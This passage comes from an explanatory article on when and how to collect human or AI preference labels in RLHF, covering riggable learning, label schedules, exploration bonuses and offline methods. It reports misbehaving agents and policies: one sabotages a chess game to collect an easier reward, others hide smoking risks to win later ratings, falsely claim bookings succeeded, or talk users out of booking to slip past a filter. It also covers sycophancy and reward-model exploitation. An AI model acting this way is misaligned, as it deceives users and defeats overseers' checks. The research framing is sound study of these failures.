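Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Being told to become a banker leads to a reward of 10, and being told to become a doctor leads to a reward of 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes the parents would say:

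| Child's beliefs about the parents | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first case, the child learns the same fact from either parent. In the last, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents' answers are independent, the child's choice of parent can't make "banker" more likely, but it still decides the career when the parents happen to disagree.

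A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child in the last case loses 1 point for asking the mother, under either career. The child still asks her and earns 9 points instead of 1. Yet asking her scores 1 point less than asking the father by either standard, with 9 instead of 10 by the banker's and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The main theorem proves a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every complete history. Both processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

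The banker's and doctor's reward functions are $R_B$ and $R_D$. For the independent coin tosses, the matching uninfluenceable process assigns $\frac{3}{2}R_B - \frac{1}{2}R_D$ when both parents would say banker, $\frac{3}{2}R_D - \frac{1}{2}R_B$ when both would say doctor, and $\frac{1}{2}R_B + \frac{1}{2}R_D$ when they would disagree. If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two assigned functions is $R_B$.

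The theorem doesn't make every unriggable process safe. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play white or black in a chess game depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable, but it will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

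### How much of this applies to ordinary RLHF?

Online RLHF has some of the features that make a learning process influenceable, because the policy's outputs affect what the next reward model learns. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

But their agent knows how the learning process works and plans for the reward function it will end up with. Ordinary RLHF doesn't train a policy to do that, because it reinforces each response only for its score under the current reward model. If two responses both score 1, they receive the same reinforcement, even if one would also make the judge more lenient next week. The policy may still change later labels by accident, or learn to mislead the judge about the current response.

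This protection weakens when one training episode includes several rounds of feedback. In another task by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The policy learned to leave out the dangers in its first answer, which raised its later ratings. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was also too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two.

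Armstrong and colleagues propose, as one remedy, using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, the child could adopt whatever the mother would have said, whether or not the child asks her. Offline elicitation offers a similar protection because a policy can't affect labels that developers collected before its training began. However, it has the coverage problems described earlier, and it doesn't correct the judge's own errors.

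### Better judges and independent checks

Developers can often reduce judge error. Giving the judge the full passage or the outcome of a purchase improved the results above without changing when preferences were elicited. Developers can also have people with more time or expertise audit a sample of comparisons. In the first example, suppose careful auditors prefer A 90% of the time. Of 20 audited comparisons, they would choose A in about 18, while the reward model predicts 6. Held-out labels from the original judge would not reveal this error, because they would match the reward model's prediction.

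Once developers know about a bias, they can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making sycophancy more common. In the two-response example, it is 0.85, which cancels B's advantage and leaves the policy at 50–50. But the penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way of telling when the user is wrong. Even then, it only stops sycophancy from increasing. The researchers haven't trained a policy with it and warn that a policy might exploit the detector's mistakes.

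Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model often missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also detected little or no change in many of the harmful policies.

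Auditing is even harder when a policy misbehaves with only a few users. If it misbehaves with 2% of them, a random audit of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers must also be willing to act on a better-informed judge's warning when most users are happy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

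## When should labels be elicited, and on which outputs?

Suppose developers trust their judge and have a budget for 60,000 labels. If they collect every label before training, the reward model has no labels for the outputs that the policy learns to produce later. If they save most of the labels for later, the policy does much of its early learning from a poor reward model. Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al. both compromised by collecting labels quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

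### Schedules that slow down

Christiano and colleagues call their schedule "label annealing". They wanted a good reward model from the start, but also labels on the new situations that an agent reaches as it learns. On the robotics tasks, once they had the initial labels, they collected more at a rate that after $F$ frames of training was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{F + 2{,}000{,}000}.$$

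The labelling rate halves by 2 million frames and falls to a third of its initial value by 4 million. The Atari experiments used 5 million in place of 2 million and lowered the rate in steps. The Atari reward model was also trained for 200 passes over the first labels before reinforcement learning began, because a policy that learns from an untrained reward model may pick up bad behaviour and never lose it.

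Ziegler and colleagues set a target for the number of labels they needed before episode $n$ of a run with $T$ episodes:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right).$$

$N$ is the total number of labels, and $N_0$ is the number collected before training. Take $N = 60{,}000$ and assume $N_0 = 10{,}000$. Halfway through the run, the target is $10{,}000 + 50{,}000 \times 0.75 = 47{,}500$ labels. With 2 million episodes, the schedule starts at one label per 20 episodes and slows steadily to zero, so only 500 labels are due in the last tenth of the run.

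The next table shows what share of its labels each schedule has used, excluding the initial ones. The Atari figures assume a run of 50 million frames and a labeling rate that falls smoothly.

| Training completed | Even schedule | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 29% | 19% |
| 25% | 25% | 52% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 89% | 94% |
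| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

Ziegler and colleagues spaced their 19 refits of the reward model evenly by label count. If that means a refit every 2,500 labels in this example, the first refit comes after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million. The policy then trains against a frozen reward model for the final 450,000 episodes, more than a fifth of the run.

Labels can also be out of date when they arrive. To avoid delays, the researchers kept at least 1,000 queries with the labellers at all times. In this example, the run initially uses 1,000 labels every 20,000 episodes, but three quarters of the way through it takes 80,000 episodes to use that many. A label that arrives late in the run may therefore apply to output from a noticeably older policy.

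Neither team compared its schedule with an even one. Their experiments show that spreading labels over training can beat collecting them all at the start, but the particular schedules are educated guesses. A policy that keeps changing until the end of training might do better with more late labels.

### Continuous collection or batches?

Although continuous collection gave Ziegler and colleagues their best summaries, they planned to abandon it. Their software had to gather labels, fit the reward model and train the policy all at once, and a bug in any of these could break the whole run. Debugging was slow because they couldn't easily change and test one part separately. They often had to switch to offline training to find a bug, then switch back.

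Quality control was the third difficulty. The labelling company often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended. Bad labelling is hard to spot quickly when the right answer is unclear, because one odd answer is weak evidence about a labeller's quality. The researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of Reddit summary comparisons.

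To measure agreement, 5% of queries went to five labellers each. If the remaining queries get one label each, the average is 1.2 labels per query, so a budget of 60,000 labels covers only 50,000 different queries.

They recommend batches instead. Each batch can take much longer to label, which leaves time to check the labellers, and the team can work on the reward model without running the rest of the system. They also cite earlier research in which batched and online training performed similarly in simulation on a restricted dialogue task.

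A few batches may capture much of the benefit. Four rounds bring half the gain of sixteen, according to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for repeated rounds. The formula assumes an equally good reward model in every round, which is optimistic if the team has to divide a fixed label budget. Splitting 60,000 labels into 20 equal batches would leave 3,000 for the first, not far above the about 2,000 that Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models needed to do much better than chance. Pooling labels across batches solves this problem in later rounds but not in the first.

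The case for collecting labels in batches is weaker with an AI judge, since nobody has to wait for labellers or check their work during a run. Asghari and colleagues, who refitted their reward model after every 64 labels, used a simulated judge of this kind. But an AI judge can still be wrong, and the software is just as complicated as with human labellers.

### Looking beyond the policy's habits

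Even well-timed labels can miss good behaviour if the policy almost never produces it. Developers can widen the comparisons by sampling from several snapshots of the policy, as Anthropic did, or by mixing old responses with new ones. But these methods only give the judge responses that some version of the policy already produces. An *exploration bonus* changes the training objective so that the policy produces responses it would otherwise rarely give.

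Xie and colleagues, who proved that online DPO can overlook a rare good response for a very long time, propose an algorithm called XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization). It works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the starting model.
2. Ask the judge which response is better, and add the comparison to all the earlier ones.
3. Train the next policy to minimise
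$$\text{DPO loss}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$
where $\tilde y_i$ is the starting model's response to prompt $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus.
4. Repeat, then keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

Minimising the sum makes the starting model's responses less likely, so the policy shifts probability to others. Consider a prompt with two possible responses, where the starting model almost always gives the worse one. Nearly every comparison then pairs that response with itself, and the DPO loss on such a pair is the same for every policy. Only the bonus changes the policy, by shifting probability to the rare response until the policy samples it. After that, the judge's labels determine whether the policy keeps producing it.

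Xie and colleagues prove that after $M$ comparisons, the policy falls short of the best penalised reward by at most about

$$(V + R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{M}},$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. $R$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ is a limit on the size of $\beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. $C$ measures coverage by the best dataset anyone could choose, instead of coverage by the starting model. With two responses, a dataset containing equal numbers of each covers every policy with $C = 2$, however rarely the starting model gives the better one.

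Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many labels, and the bound avoids online DPO's problem of growing exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. But the proof assumes that the candidates include the best policy and that step 3 finds the exact minimum. Xie and colleagues expect finding that minimum to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

The factor $e^{2R}$ is also a problem because it grows about 400-fold when the reward range rises from 2 to 5. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of growth to comparisons with a weak opponent. Suppose the current policy beats the starting model 99% of the time. Improving its responses by 1 unit of reward raises the win rate to only 99.6%. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement raises the win rate from 50% to 73%, which developers can detect with about a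 fortieth as many labels.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore trains a policy against a fixed opponent for a while, then makes that policy the next opponent. It also bases its bonus on the chance of beating the opponent rather than the estimated reward. The number of labels it needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially, at least when preferences follow a simple linear model.

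Drawing both responses from the current policy does not always work either. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs a problem where one response has reward 1 and two have reward 0. An existing algorithm, VPO, can favour the two bad responses because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. It then compares the bad responses with each other, which leaves that uncertainty unchanged. With probability at least 16%, its policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for $\frac{1}{2}e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, where $R$ is now the largest reward the algorithm allows for. That is about 11,000 rounds for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

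Li and Yan also prove that a fixed, weak opponent can waste a very large number of comparisons. They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The two responses are similar in quality, and comparing them directly tests the latest change to the policy. For a problem with a finite list of responses and no prompts, they prove that the total shortfall over $M$ rounds grows in proportion to $M^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, running 100 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round by a factor of about nine.

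### Do exploration bonuses work in practice?

An exploration bonus can fail to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, study a common theoretical version that favours reward models under which some policy could achieve a high penalised reward. With the usual KL penalty, adding the same amount to every score raises this bonus without changing the predicted preferences or the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy back towards the starting model. The versions researchers have run, including XPO's, differ from the theoretical one and do favour rare responses. Li and colleagues propose a general formula, GEB, that covers these versions and several new ones.

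All three teams that ran experiments elicited labels in three batched rounds, with a preference or reward model as the judge. In the table, "without bonus" means DPO run for the same number of rounds. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks on which another language model judges the responses. The last two rows show the share of mathematics problems that a policy solved at least once in 16 attempts.

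| Team | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | New prompts, same judge | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 36.1% | 40.1% |
| Li and colleagues | New prompts, Llama policy | 73.1% | 74.3–75.0% |
| Li and colleagues | OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
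| Li and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so most of the chat gains could be due to chance. Their comparison also included an existing model trained with a simple method, which compares the best and worst of eight responses per prompt. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval (31.7%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%). That method generates four times as many responses as XPO, and the judge has to assess all eight to find the best and worst.

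Policies trained with a bonus, using XPO or SE-POPO, also wrote responses about 4% longer than those trained without one. Chen and colleagues explain that the bonus makes the other response less likely, which indirectly favours longer responses and could aggravate an existing length bias in the judge.

The mathematics results are more convincing because the researchers chose problems on which exploration should matter. Li and colleagues began with about 17,000 training problems and removed those that the starting model solved within two attempts. The model rarely produced correct answers to the remaining 12,000. A program checked the answers, so a policy couldn't score higher by matching a judge's taste. These results suggest that exploration helps most when good responses are rare and the judge can recognise them reliably. On ordinary chat prompts, the starting model often gives a decent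 response, so an exploration bonus has less room to improve the output.

Teams can use these methods without collecting labels continuously. According to Xie and colleagues, XPO's guarantee still holds if developers collect larger batches in fewer rounds, add comparisons from the starting model, or draw the second response from a randomly chosen earlier snapshot of the model.

### Making the most of a fixed dataset

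A language model can easily write new responses, but trying out a half-trained policy on a physical robot can be slow and dangerous. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) avoids this by asking the judge only about behaviour that has already been recorded. Its method, OPRL, picks the pair of recorded clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, has the judge label it, refits the ensemble and repeats. It then scores the whole dataset with the learned reward and trains a policy on that data without further interaction with the environment.

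Each answer affects the next question, but elicitation is still offline because the judge never sees the new policy's behaviour. The training algorithm therefore has to keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

In a small maze, 15 labels were enough for this approach to train a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward for a million recorded steps. The approach can also teach behaviour that no recording shows in full. A policy learned to circle the maze anticlockwise using recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points, along with a person's preferences between short clips. No clip contained a complete circle, but the policy could join pieces of different journeys.

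Choosing clips by disagreement usually beat random choice. On a scale where 100 is the result with the true reward, disagreement scored 94 and random choice 78 in the small maze, and 86 and 72 in a larger one, averaged over three runs. Shin and colleagues write that disagreement beat random choice on all five of their main tasks, but in their results for a traffic-merging task, random choice scored higher, 110 to 89.

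They also discovered that many standard benchmarks can't test reward learning. They replaced every reward in a dataset with the average reward or with zero, then trained policies as usual:

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Maze, small | 104 | 57 | 55 |
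| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 |

On HalfCheetah, a policy trained with all rewards set to zero did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Without rewards, the training algorithm imitates the recorded behaviour, which works well if that behaviour is already good. A high score on such a dataset is therefore not evidence that offline preferences were enough. The reward mattered in the mazes, where the recorded journeys go to many different places and imitation doesn't lead to the right one.

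OPRL can spend labels on parts of the reward function that a good policy would never need. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore look for disagreement about long-term value. They train several reward models, use each to train a value function, and choose the pair of recorded trajectories that maximises

$$\left|\,(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\,\right|,$$

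where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the trajectories. Suppose $V_i$ gives the trajectories values of 10 and 4. If $V_j$ gives them 7 and 1, the expression is zero, because both functions prefer the first trajectory by the same margin. If $V_j$ gives them 6 and 8, the expression is 8, and a label would help to settle which trajectory is better.

After collecting the labels, OPRIDE lowers the discount factor wherever the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain rewards far in the future count for less. For example, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the weight on a reward 100 steps away from 37% to less than 0.003%. Yang and colleagues report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries.

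Sim-OPRL, an algorithm from 2024, fits a model of the environment to the recordings and asks the judge about behaviour simulated with that model. The judge can then compare behaviour that nobody recorded, without any risk to a real robot. But the simulation extrapolates from the recordings, so it is least reliable in situations they hardly cover.

### Repairing a reward instead of learning one

Developers sometimes already have a reward function that is right in most situations. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a 2025 method, uses preferences to learn a correction that it adds to a hand-written reward function. It works in rounds and searches for the few situations in which the hand-written reward causes the policy to behave badly. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, it needed fewer preferences than methods that learn the whole reward from preferences, such as a standard online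 RLHF baseline.

Correcting a reward model can take fewer labels than learning the reward from scratch. In the example with behaviours A, B and C, only C's score was wrong, and a few comparisons between B and C reveal the error. To learn the reward from scratch, the developers would also need enough labels to establish that B is better than A.

Repairing a written reward function saves labels only if the function is mostly right. If it is wrong almost everywhere, the correction is as complicated as a new reward function. Repair still requires fresh labels, because some flaws in the written reward may become apparent only after the policy has learned to exploit them.

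### Signs that a policy needs new labels

Developers can set aside a small part of the labeling budget for monitoring and collect a larger batch when the results justify it, rather than follow a fixed timetable. Ziegler and colleagues collected validation labels at a constant rate throughout training. Each label covered two responses from the starting model and two from the current policy. The researchers used these labels to measure how often the current policy beat the starting model, then added them to the reward model's training data.

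The most direct check is the reward model's accuracy on fresh outputs. Suppose it correctly predicts 74% of held-out labels from the last batch, but only 65% of labels on 200 new pairs. The standard error of the 65% figure is about 3.4 points, so the drop is probably real. It could still be due only to the new pairs being harder to judge because their outputs are closer in quality.

The predicted probabilities help distinguish these cases. If the reward model gives its preferred response an average probability of 66%, we should expect an accuracy of about 65%, and the pairs are close. If the average is 85% but accuracy is still 65%, the scores are wrong for the new outputs, as C's score was in the A/B/C example.

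Without querying the judge, developers can also measure how far the policy has moved from the one whose outputs were last labeled, which may be much closer than the starting model. No single threshold suits every task. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policies reached a KL divergence of 6 for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment, and offline labels still worked about as well as online ones. A team could record the divergence at which accuracy began to fall in one round and collect the next batch shortly before the policy moves that far again. Because KL divergence is an average, it also makes sense to check individual responses that have become thousands of times more likely since the last batch.

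The third sign is a growing gap between the learned reward and the quality people find in spot checks. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the two comparable by converting reward differences into expected win rates. Suppose the current policy's responses score 1.5 points higher than the starting model's, before any rescaling. If that lead were the same for every pair, the policy should win about 82% of comparisons. If it wins only 70%, the real lead is closer to 0.85 points. When the learned lead grows from one check to the next but the win rate doesn't, further training against the same reward model is probably exploiting its errors.

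This check becomes less sensitive once the policy beats the starting model almost every time, so later in training a recent snapshot of the policy is a better opponent. Careful auditors should do some of the checking, because the usual judge's answers can't reveal that judge's biases.
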